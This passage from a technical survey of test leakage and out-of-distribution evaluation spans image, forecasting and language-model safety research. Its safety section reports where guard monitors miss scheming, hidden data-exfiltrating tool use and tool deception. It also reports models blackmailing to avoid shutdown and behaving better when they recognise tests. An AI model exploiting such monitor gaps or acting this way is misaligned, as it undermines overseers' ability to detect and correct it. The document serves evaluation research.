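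The difference is plausible because this experiment concerns ordinary test leakage. The model was trained on each leaked function with its correct label, over ten passes through a small training set. In pretraining, a copied image appears among hundreds of millions of others, with a caption that may not name its class. The experiment also involves no outliers, so we can't assume an effect of the same size in OOD detection.

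Evertz and colleagues also tested seven existing language models for leakage by asking them to complete code and descriptions of changes from one of the datasets. No model reproduced any of the 200 samples, even approximately. They consider leakage unlikely in this case, and found no pages from the relevant projects in the web crawls listed for GPT-3. But a model can benefit from an example without being able to recite it, so this kind of test is better at confirming leakage than ruling it out.

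### Retraining CLIP without the closest matches

CLIP became known partly for its accuracy on drawings, paintings and other unusual pictures of ordinary objects. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, contains sketches of the thousand ImageNet-1K classes. Researchers designed it to be out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

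CLIP classified sketches more accurately the more closely they resembled something in LAION, from 35% for sketches with no similar counterpart up to 69% for those with duplicates. As with the copied photographs, some sketches may be more typical and therefore both easier to classify and more common.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP. They started from 200 million LAION images and added the ImageNet training set. For each test image t, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, with similarity s*(t), and removed every LAION image x for which

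s(t, x) > s*(t)

The remaining training data is no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. If CLIP did well on sketches only because of close matches in its training data, then CLIP trained on the remaining data should do about as badly as a network trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| LAION images removed | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Ordinary ImageNet photographs |
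|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 68.66 |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.78 | 69.35 | 68.34 |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.92 | 69.48 | 68.71 |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.12 | 67.88 | 68.05 |

Removing the closest matches lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. Having less training data does not explain this drop, since the removed images make up only 4% of the data, and an earlier cut from about 400 million images to 200 million had lowered accuracy by less than one point. But a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary photographs, would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's advantage over such a network was 36 points with the full data and still 31 points after the removal, so the closest matches account for about 15% of the advantage.

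The experiment is much stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and accuracy. It rules out the simplest explanation of CLIP's robustness, that its training data contained the test images or close matches to them. It does not show that CLIP can handle a style of picture it has never encountered, because sketches of other objects, and less similar sketches of the same objects, remained in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues state that they did not measure this ability.

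To measure it, they would have had to remove every sketch from LAION. This would require a nearly perfect classifier for sketches, and it isn't obvious what should count as a sketch. They ask whether a tattoo does, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph. Other test sets, such as one made up of photographs that an older network misclassified, have no clear category to remove.

### Forecasting models tested on their own pretraining data

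Leakage seems to have done more damage in time-series forecasting, where there are far fewer public datasets. Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of series, such as electricity demand or road traffic, and then forecast a new series without further training. This tests OOD generalization if the new series comes from a different distribution.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data used by 22 such models. Of 401 datasets, only 6% had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Overlap is hard to detect from dataset names, because one electricity dataset circulates under at least three names, and two collections use the same name for different data, Uber rides in one and Lyft rides in the other.

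Some benchmarks have therefore accidentally tested models on their own pretraining data. In one, three of the test datasets were in the pretraining data of some of the models. Meyer and colleagues write that this exposure led to a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best unexposed models. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, and they do not say what the percentages are relative to. Most likely, the unexposed models' errors were 47% to 184% higher, which would make the exposed models' errors 32% to 65% lower. This fits the paper's statement elsewhere that leakage has improved scores by over 50%.

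On the datasets that had not leaked, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%. The contrast strongly suggests that leakage inflated the results, but it is between different models on different datasets.

Meyer and colleagues also describe an experiment with Moirai, one of these models, that compares a version pretrained on some of the test data with a version trained on a clean collection. The leaked version's average percentage error was lower by 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one, possibly because larger models memorise more. These averages need caution, because the published table appears to repeat some figures under two datasets, and the two versions may differ in more than the leaked data. For taxi traffic at medium range, the leaked version was worse at all three sizes.

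Forecasts can also benefit from training data that doesn't include the test series. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on several hundred series, including seven national stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. One version was trained on the seven indices up to the end of 2019, and the other on the same indices through 2020, including the crash at the start of the pandemic. Up to 1 May, the second version's average error was 190 index points, compared with 217 for the first. After that, the two were equally accurate.

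The second version was not trained on the S&P 500, so a search for copies of the test data would have found nothing, but its training data included the same crash in other countries. No forecaster could have had that information in early 2020, so this is leakage even by the most permissive standard. The only reliable protection is to test on observations made after the pretraining data of every model in the comparison ends.

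Newer benchmarks try to provide data that models have not seen in pretraining. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) assembles 50 fresh datasets for testing without leakage. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) includes newly collected data in its comparison of six foundation models with statistical methods and a trained network. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) uses data that keeps arriving. In its first results, which cover ten datasets, foundation models consistently beat the classical statistical methods, so leakage does not fully explain their advantage in earlier benchmarks.

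### Whether coverage counts as leakage

Researchers disagree about how to treat a model that was trained on no copy of the test data but on a lot of similar data. Meyer and colleagues argue that any pretraining data should be allowed. They say restrictions would hold models back, and nobody could enforce them because outsiders can't check pretraining collections that are so large and often undisclosed. They hold benchmark designers responsible for finding test data that is new.

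This position makes sense for anyone choosing a product. The deployed model keeps everything it learned in pretraining. If it flags automobiles because it has seen a million of them, it will also flag them in use, so excluding that knowledge from the test would understate its performance. A high score is then evidence that the system can handle inputs absent from its fine-tuning data, provided its pretraining data covers them about as well as it covered the test inputs.

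The opposing view is that the score measures how well the training data covers the test, and that researchers should not present it as evidence that a model can handle the unknown. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this doubt at the start of their paper, when they question how meaningful CLIP's scores are if the web contains so many images like those in the tests. On this view, a score on sketches or automobiles is weak evidence of how a model will handle a new kind of medical scan, a component that only one factory makes, or a bacterium discovered next year.

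The two views concern different claims and conflict only when someone uses a score on well-covered inputs to predict performance on poorly covered ones. A deployed detector's miss rate depends on the mix of outliers it receives, as it did for the detector that missed 5% of outliers from a known source and 40% of all others. A photo-sharing site may receive mostly objects that are common on the web, and a factory mostly objects that are not, but a benchmark of cats, trucks and house numbers would give the detector the same score in either place.

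Testing on data from after the training cutoff removes exact copies and most near-copies, and it prevents a model from learning about a crash in one country's stock market from other countries' markets. It doesn't remove familiar concepts. A photograph of a truck taken tomorrow cannot be in any existing training set, but the network has already been trained on other photographs of trucks. *LiveHouse-TS* likewise shows that forecasting models can handle new measurements, though not necessarily new kinds of process.

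The most direct test would be to pretrain the same network twice, once with and once without a concept, and compare how well each version flags it. This takes a moderate amount of computing for small models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed several days on eight processors for each version of CLIP. Finding every picture of the concept is harder, and only people with access to the pretraining data can try.

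An easier approach is to report separate scores for test outliers with and without close counterparts in the pretraining data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for sketches. The 35% accuracy on the least familiar sketches is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar input than CLIP's average of about 50%, though even those sketches belong to a style familiar to the model. When the pretraining data is secret, a public collection such as LAION could serve as a rough substitute. Without such a comparison, developers can claim only that the outliers were missing from the data they added themselves.

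## Testing safety monitors on failures kept out of their training

A guard model is a classifier that reads a language model's conversations and flags unsafe ones. Its developers want to know whether it will also catch kinds of misbehaviour nobody has anticipated. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard to test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, so researchers would first have to discover several new kinds of failure. Once they published these failures, developers would probably train the next generation of models on them.

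In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, and the smallest drop in accuracy was 6.5 points. The public prompts may have been in the models' training data, which could explain the drop. But the new prompts also express harmful requests less openly, so they may be harder.

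Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by training their own monitors on data that excludes certain known failures. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), resembles leave-one-dataset-out testing but withholds seven kinds of failure at once.

### What MOOD leaves out

The guard models train on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another graded how harmful those responses were. Developers may also use 533,620 general instruction-following examples and any pretrained model, but nothing else.

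Feng and colleagues checked whether the seven failures were missing from the training data. They gave a judge model a written description of each failure and had it look for matches in samples of the training and test conversations.

| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Matches in guard training data (%) | Matches in test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request because the user got around its restrictions | 2.9 | 98.0 |
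| Missing tools | Pretends that a software tool exists or that a failed call succeeded | 1.4 | 99.2 |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send the user's data to someone | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.6 | 99.6 |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 0.3 | 100.0 |
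| Controlling behaviour | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | 7.8 | 92.8 |

This audit looks for the same kind of content, which a search for copied text would miss. Feng and colleagues also found that the training and test conversations overlap a lot in length and reading difficulty, so a monitor can't separate them by those traits alone.

The result for controlling behaviour is less reassuring. If the sample is representative, 7.8% would be about 6,600 training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge and cite examples in an appendix, but these are all test conversations that the judge failed to match, so they don't show that the matches in the training data are wrong. Some responses written with harmful intent could easily resemble controlling behaviour, which is also the failure the guard models detect best.

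### Combining a guard score with an OOD score

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags 1% (about 22) of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. They then report recall, the percentage of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags.

They combine the guard model's score with those of two OOD detectors. One uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. This model was trained on the safe conversations. The other detector uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations for the conversation and its activations for safe training conversations.

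The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

Feng and colleagues avoid tuning λ on the held-out failures by choosing the largest λ that does not lower recall on 784 unsafe conversations of the known kinds.

Suppose that safe conversations usually have an OOD score of about 60, and λ is 0.1. The added term raises their monitor scores by about 6, so the threshold also rises by about 6. An unfamiliar conversation with an OOD score of 90 gains 9 points, which brings it 3 points closer to the threshold. If λ is too large, a few odd but safe conversations push the threshold up so far that the monitor misses known failures with ordinary wording.

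### Recall on known and unseen failures

The table gives results, in per cent, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. The averages over the seven unseen failures are calculated from the individual results.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of failure | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
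| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Harmless Swahili conversations flagged | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

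Feng and colleagues report that the guard model catches 38.8% of failures on average and that both detectors together catch 45.7%, but these averages include the known failures. The guard model catches less than a third of the unseen failures on average, compared with nine tenths of the known ones.

Recall also depends on how familiar the prompts are. The test prompts for scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour come from HH-RLHF, as in training, and only the responses are of a new kind. The guard model's recall averages 57% on these three and 12% on the other four, whose prompts are also unfamiliar.

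The OOD detectors mostly help with failures that the guard model already catches fairly often. On insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception, no combination in the table exceeds 9%. This is surprising, because a request to complete a program looks very different from ordinary chat, and the Mahalanobis distance flags almost all Swahili. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false claim at the end of a long exchange hardly changes it.

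MOOD also can't show whether a detector responds to the failure or only to the unusual form of the conversation. Recall on jailbreaks rises from 46% to 70% with both detectors, but the benchmark has no harmless prompts of equally unusual form, so a monitor that also flagged 70% of those would get the same score. Fomin's mixed datasets are better for testing this because they contain both harmless and malicious prompts.

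### The cost in false alarms

The only harmless OOD data in MOOD are 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them, although its threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless in-distribution conversations. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, 2% of them in an unfamiliar language, this would add almost 20,000 daily false alarms to the about 10,000 that the developer had planned for.

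Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines "normal" for the detector lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering recall on the failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. That may be too optimistic, because developers would have to repeat this for every new language, file format and use. MOOD also contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the test cannot show whether the 20 examples made the monitor accept those too. The guard model's 0.0% false-alarm rate is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a guard model that cannot judge Swahili might accept everything.

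Perplexity looks like a better trade-off on these figures. It provides 4.9 of the 7.9 points that the two detectors together add, and the monitor flags 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

### How far the gains depend on choices made by the authors

Feng and colleagues chose λ without using the OOD test sets, but they apparently used those sets to design the detector. They compared six versions of the Mahalanobis detector on them and used the best in the main experiments. That version raises average recall on the unseen failures by 6.8 points over the guard model, while the other five raise it by 0.6 to 2.1 points. They do argue that the chosen version should work because it uses the activations at the last word of the conversation, where the guard model makes its decision. Still, a developer who had to pick a version without seeing the test results might have gained much less.

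The comparison of versions used only Gemma 2 9B, but the chosen version also helped with five other models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. It raised recall on the unseen failures by 3.0 to 8.6 points across all six models, so the improvement is unlikely to be specific to one model. But all six were tested on the same seven failures, so the results don't show that this version would also be best for other failures.

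The gain is smaller at a stricter threshold. If the monitor may flag only 0.5% of safe conversations, adding both detectors raises average recall (known failures included) by 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%. A developer with millions of conversations to screen might need a threshold at least this strict.

Feng and colleagues also emphasize that a small guard model with OOD detectors can outperform a guard model 20 times its size. This holds for Qwen2.5, where the smallest model with both detectors catches 29.9% of the unseen failures on average, compared with 28.5% for the largest guard model alone. For Gemma 2, the largest guard model alone does better, catching 32.9% compared with 27.4% for the smallest model with both detectors.

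### Whether more varied training data solves the problem

A commercial guard model trains on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set includes, and this variety might itself help it recognise new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the held-out failures to the training data and measured recall on the rest. But recall could also improve because an added failure resembles one still held out. For instance, training on hidden tool use raises recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

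They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. For each failure, the "union" counts a conversation as detected if any of six guard models flags it, each trained on one of the other failures. "All-but-one" uses a single guard model trained on all six together. Both can benefit from training on failures similar to the one being tested, but only all-but-one can learn something that requires combining several failures. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B in per cent.

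| Held-out failure | Original training data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

All-but-one does far better than the union on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or worse on most other failures. Across all six models, it does better in 19 of 42 comparisons, including every one for scheming. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

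The comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six models in the union is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so the union can flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. All-but-one raises average recall on the held-out failure from the original guard model's 31.3% to 51.8%, a much larger gain than the OOD detectors provide. It also gains at least 11 points with each of the other five models.

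But some of these gains may come from a shortcut. Every conversation in the added sets is unsafe, so a guard model trained on one set of tool calls could learn to flag tool calls in general. Recall on the other set would then rise for the wrong reason, and the safe conversations used to set the threshold might not reveal it. Adding harmless tool calls and secure code to both training and testing would settle this. It would also be useful to know what OOD detectors add to a guard model trained on the more varied data, since developers are more likely to deploy such a model than one trained on MOOD's narrow set.

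### Failures that pretraining had covered

MOOD removes the seven failures only from post-training data. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 had surely already been pretrained on web text about flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn most of their safety behaviour in post-training.

Their results partly support this. Recall on insecure code was zero, so descriptions of a failure in the pretraining data are not enough for a guard model to flag it. But a low score doesn't show that pretraining contributed nothing. Feng and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained to follow instructions, without specialized safety data. Given written rules for judging conversations, it flagged 14.7% of hidden tool use, compared with 2.8% for the guard model. It apparently used relevant information from pretraining that the guard model didn't.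 The evidence is weak, though, because this approach did much worse on most other failures, and with the other five models it flagged nothing at the 1% threshold.

Pretraining plays a larger role in experiments on how models behave than in experiments on how they classify. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios with an incentive to do harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained a model on generated documents that resemble pretraining data. Some described the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training doesn't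 cover a situation. If so, pretraining matters most for the failures that MOOD leaves out.

Excluding failures from post-training is therefore a reasonable way to imitate a gap in safety training, but it does not reproduce a failure that is entirely new to the model. Both model families date from 2024, before researchers had created most of MOOD's test conversations. A newer model may have been pretrained on articles about scheming and sycophancy, or on MOOD itself, and could score higher without being better at detecting a failure no one has described.

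### Training a model on scenarios like its evaluation

Developers also evaluate the assistant itself, and those evaluations leak if its training data resembles them. To measure the effect of this leakage, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the evaluations, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant refuses to act unethically. The table gives the share of misaligned responses, averaged over evaluations of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

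| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

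Thousands of examples of correct behaviour in near-copies of the test lowered the rate by only a third. The quality of the reasoning in the responses mattered much more. The advice data, which consists of ordinary chats where the user, not the assistant, has to make the difficult choice, shows the same thing. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit its principles more closely.

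The model trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the evaluation's scores about the same on it as the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice. On a broader automated assessment covering many other situations, the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on the evaluation's kind of scenario can hide misalignment without reducing it much in other situations.

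However, they also used the evaluation to compare many training datasets and pick the best. That makes it a validation set in the earlier sense, even for the advice data, which looks nothing like it. The 1% result is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and the broader assessment is the better test.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation, while Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Models with similar scores can still behave differently elsewhere. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

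Both models also recognised tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a Transformer news article, quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 often identified alignment evaluations as tests and then behaved unusually well. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail suite for Haiku 4.5. The suite consisted of many variants of three core scenarios, and the model had often remarked that it was being tested.

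Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that training on examples that resemble test scenarios might make a model better at recognising tests. Nobody has shown that this is why the two Claude models became better at it, and there may be other reasons. If such training does have this effect, it can make the evaluation less informative even when the model never sees the test itself.

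### Keeping a test separate

Anthropic describes stricter rules in its April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Training excludes public evaluation datasets by means of canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find and filter out a dataset. The company also says that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training. When it finds a serious problem, it uses three separate sources of data:

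- a new set of training examples meant to fix the problem;
- a simple evaluation that recreates the problem, for comparing possible fixes;
- broader audits and monitoring of real use, which it does not train against.

This corresponds to the division into auxiliary, validation and test outliers. The separation isn't complete, because Anthropic uses the audits to decide which problems to fix, so they influence later training. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that repeated adjustment against an evaluation can distort its results much as direct training does. It considers the risk low for Mythos Preview, but outsiders can't check that judgement without the training data. Good rules also don't guarantee that a test stays separate, since technical errors can break them. During the same model's training, one such error let the reward code read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of episodes,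 which Anthropic had meant to prevent.

Another approach is to restrict training to one subject and test on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Its scores were 9.1 points higher on average across all 53. It improved significantly, in the statistical sense, on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on 3.

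In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. A third model, whose added data contained no health or science conversations, improved on health evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations as in the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, so the gains must come from the rewards rather than from familiarity with the conversations.

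These experiments are good evidence that better behaviour can carry over to new subjects, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The added data rewards honesty in health conversations, and an evaluation of deception also tests honesty, though in other settings. The other 95% of the training data may also resemble some of the evaluations. Both models were trained on that data, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own, but the added conversations may have strengthened behaviour the models had already learned from it.

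To apply MOOD's design to a whole assistant, a developer would have to remove one kind of failure, such as deception about tools, from all of the assistant's safety training and then test for that failure. Only a developer with access to the full post-training data could do this, and they would have to repeat the post-training for each failure they removed.

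## What out-of-distribution data a deployed system receives

Feng and colleagues already had the failures they withheld from their monitors. A developer about to deploy a system needs examples of the outliers it will receive, but may have to wait until it is in use to get them. Many deployed systems record real outliers that can improve a detector. But these are usually unlabelled and mixed with far more ordinary inputs, and in published experiments much of the improvement can disappear when later outliers differ from the recorded ones.

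### When real outliers become available

Developers know about some outliers before deployment. A screw manufacturer knows that some screws come out damaged and can photograph them with the camera that the detector will use. Inspectors have already separated good screws from bad ones, so labeling the photographs takes little extra work. The factory-defect benchmark that Liznerski and colleagues used contains such pictures. Developers may even have discarded useful examples. Tamang and colleagues give the case of a handwriting dataset whose makers drop illegible characters, although users will still write them.

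Other outliers appear only after a system is deployed. A laboratory that sorts bacterial DNA, the task that Fort and colleagues studied, has plenty of outliers but doesn't know which sequences they are. The time it takes to get labels depends on the task. A new bacterium has no label until somebody identifies it, whereas a forecast of electricity demand gets its label as soon as the operator measures the demand. Tamang and colleagues give such forecasts as an example of models that fail when the climate changes or renewable energy spreads.

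In the worst case, the first outlier a deployed system receives is an event that does harm before developers can train on it. The stock-market crash of early 2020, which Meyer and colleagues used in their forecasting experiment, had already cost investors money by the time anyone could have added it to a training set. Developers can prepare with older or simulated crashes, but the error bounds for unseen outliers depend on assumptions that nobody can check beforehand.

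One system can face all of these. A paper-sorting plant may have pictures of batteries, record unfamiliar packaging every day, and have no pictures of fireworks until one explodes.

### Learning from unlabelled wild data

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, propose training on the inputs that a classifier receives after deployment. They model this wild data as a mixture in which a share π of the inputs are outliers:

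P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

The developer knows neither π nor which inputs are the outliers. WOODS, the method they propose, looks for the detector that accepts the fewest wild inputs while respecting two limits:

minimize P_wild(accept), subject to P_in(flag) ≤ α and classification error ≤ τ

The developer can estimate P_wild(accept) from the recorded inputs and the other two quantities from labelled training data. The objective works because

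P_wild(accept) = π · P_out(accept) + (1 − π) · (1 − P_in(flag))

When the detector flags a fixed share α of in-distribution inputs, it can accept fewer wild inputs only by accepting fewer outliers. Suppose the share of outliers among wild inputs, π, is 10% and α is 5%. A detector that catches every outlier accepts 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the wild inputs, and one that misses 30% of outliers accepts 88.5%. If π is 1%, the two detectors differ by only 0.3 percentage points, which sampling noise can easily hide. Accordingly, the error bound that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove for a two-class problem grows in proportion to 1/π.

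A network can't learn directly from yes-or-no decisions, so WOODS replaces them with smooth losses. It scores an image by its energy, −log Σ_j exp f_j(x), where f_j(x) is the classifier's raw output for class j. Training pushes the energy below zero for in-distribution images and above zero for outliers. Whenever the network exceeds one of the two limits, WOODS raises the penalty for exceeding it.

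The method assumes that the ordinary part of the wild data looks like the labelled data. If a camera's lens yellows after installation, all new photographs differ from the training set, and the objective rewards a detector for flagging them all. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) therefore divides the mixture into three parts:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_covariate + π_s · P_semantic

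Here the classifier should still label the covariate-shifted inputs, such as the yellowed photographs, and the detector should flag only the new classes.

### Whether the wild outliers came from the test collection

Katz-Samuels and colleagues simulated their wild data by mixing half of the CIFAR training images with outliers, which made up 10% of the mixture by default. They used the other half as labelled data. In the main experiment, they trained a separate detector for each test collection and took the wild outliers from that collection. For house numbers, they used 70% of the images for training and validation and the rest for testing, so the test outliers were different images from the same source.

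They also ran the experiment with 300,000 random images as the wild outliers, which they describe as a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. For CIFAR-100, the table gives FPR95, the percentage of outliers accepted. The last average is calculated from the individual results.

| Test outliers | Energy score, no outliers in training | WOODS, wild outliers from the test collection | WOODS, random images as wild outliers |
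|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8 | 0.5 | 71.7 |
| Scenes: LSUN, shrunk | 79.5 | 0.4 | 59.3 |
| Scenes: LSUN, cropped | 35.3 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Textures | 79.4 | 17.9 | 61.4 |
| Scenes: Places365 | 80.6 | 37.9 | 64.2 |
| Average | 72.1 | 11.5 | 54.3 |

WOODS lowers average FPR95 by 60.6 points with wild outliers from the test collection, but by 17.8 points with random images, less than a third as much. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 falls from 32.9% to 3.8% with matching outliers and to 9.6% with random images, so about four fifths of the gain remains. The comparison is imperfect because the networks trained for 100 epochs in the matching experiments and 50 in the others, but that difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to 71.7% on house numbers.

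Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the matching case "stationary" and report results with and without a match. A less obvious problem is that each stationary experiment uses only one kind of outlier. When they used random web images as the wild outliers and different random web images as the test outliers, the CIFAR-100 detector accepted 55.5% of the test outliers. The wild and test outliers matched as well as they did in the house-number experiment, but random web images are far more varied than house numbers. A deployed system that receives many kinds of outlier may therefore do much worse than the house-number result suggests, even if its outliers never change.

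They also chose settings using known validation outliers, which a developer with only unlabelled data doesn't have. Their appendix describes a substitute that considers only the candidate detectors that flag at most α of held-out in-distribution inputs, and chooses the one that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs. This is the version to use in practice, and it relies on the same identity as the training objective.

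### Coping with ordinary inputs in the mixture

Ordinary images in the mixture harm Outlier Exposure just as the cats and dogs in Tiny ImageNet did. In the experiments with random images and CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure accepted 46.5% of house numbers when it trained on a clean set and 80.2% when only 5% of the supposed outliers were real. For WOODS, the figures were 62.1% and 74.5%. WOODS is therefore no better than Outlier Exposure on clean data, but its performance drops less when the data is contaminated.

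Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, start from the cost of collecting and annotating a large clean set and change the loss instead. The −log p penalty in Outlier Exposure becomes very large as a class probability p approaches zero. A classifier that is sure an image shows a truck gives the other classes probabilities near zero, so the ordinary images in the mixture produce the largest penalties. Fukuda and Aizawa keep only the first few terms of the series

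−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

so that the penalty stays bounded. (Their paper prints factorials in the denominators, which would give a different function, though also a bounded one.) With CIFAR-10 and 5% real outliers, this lowered FPR95 from 28.4% to 15.1% on house numbers and from 24.7% to 4.9% on shrunken LSUN scenes. When half of the set consisted of real outliers, the gains were about one point or less. These tests used random images for training and other collections for testing, so the improvement does not depend on matching outliers.

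Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, filter the wild data before training on it. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data and compute the average gradient of its loss, which is the average direction in which the training examples would still change its weights.
2. For each wild input, compute the gradient using the classifier's own predicted label, and subtract the average.
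3. Find the single direction v along which these differences are largest overall. An input's score is the square of its difference's component along v.
4. Select the inputs that score above a threshold T, which about 95% of labelled images stay below, and train a detector to separate them from the labelled data.

Du and colleagues bound both kinds of filtering error. For ordinary inputs that the filter wrongly selects, the bound is

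error ≤ (8β / T) · R* + terms that shrink as the datasets grow

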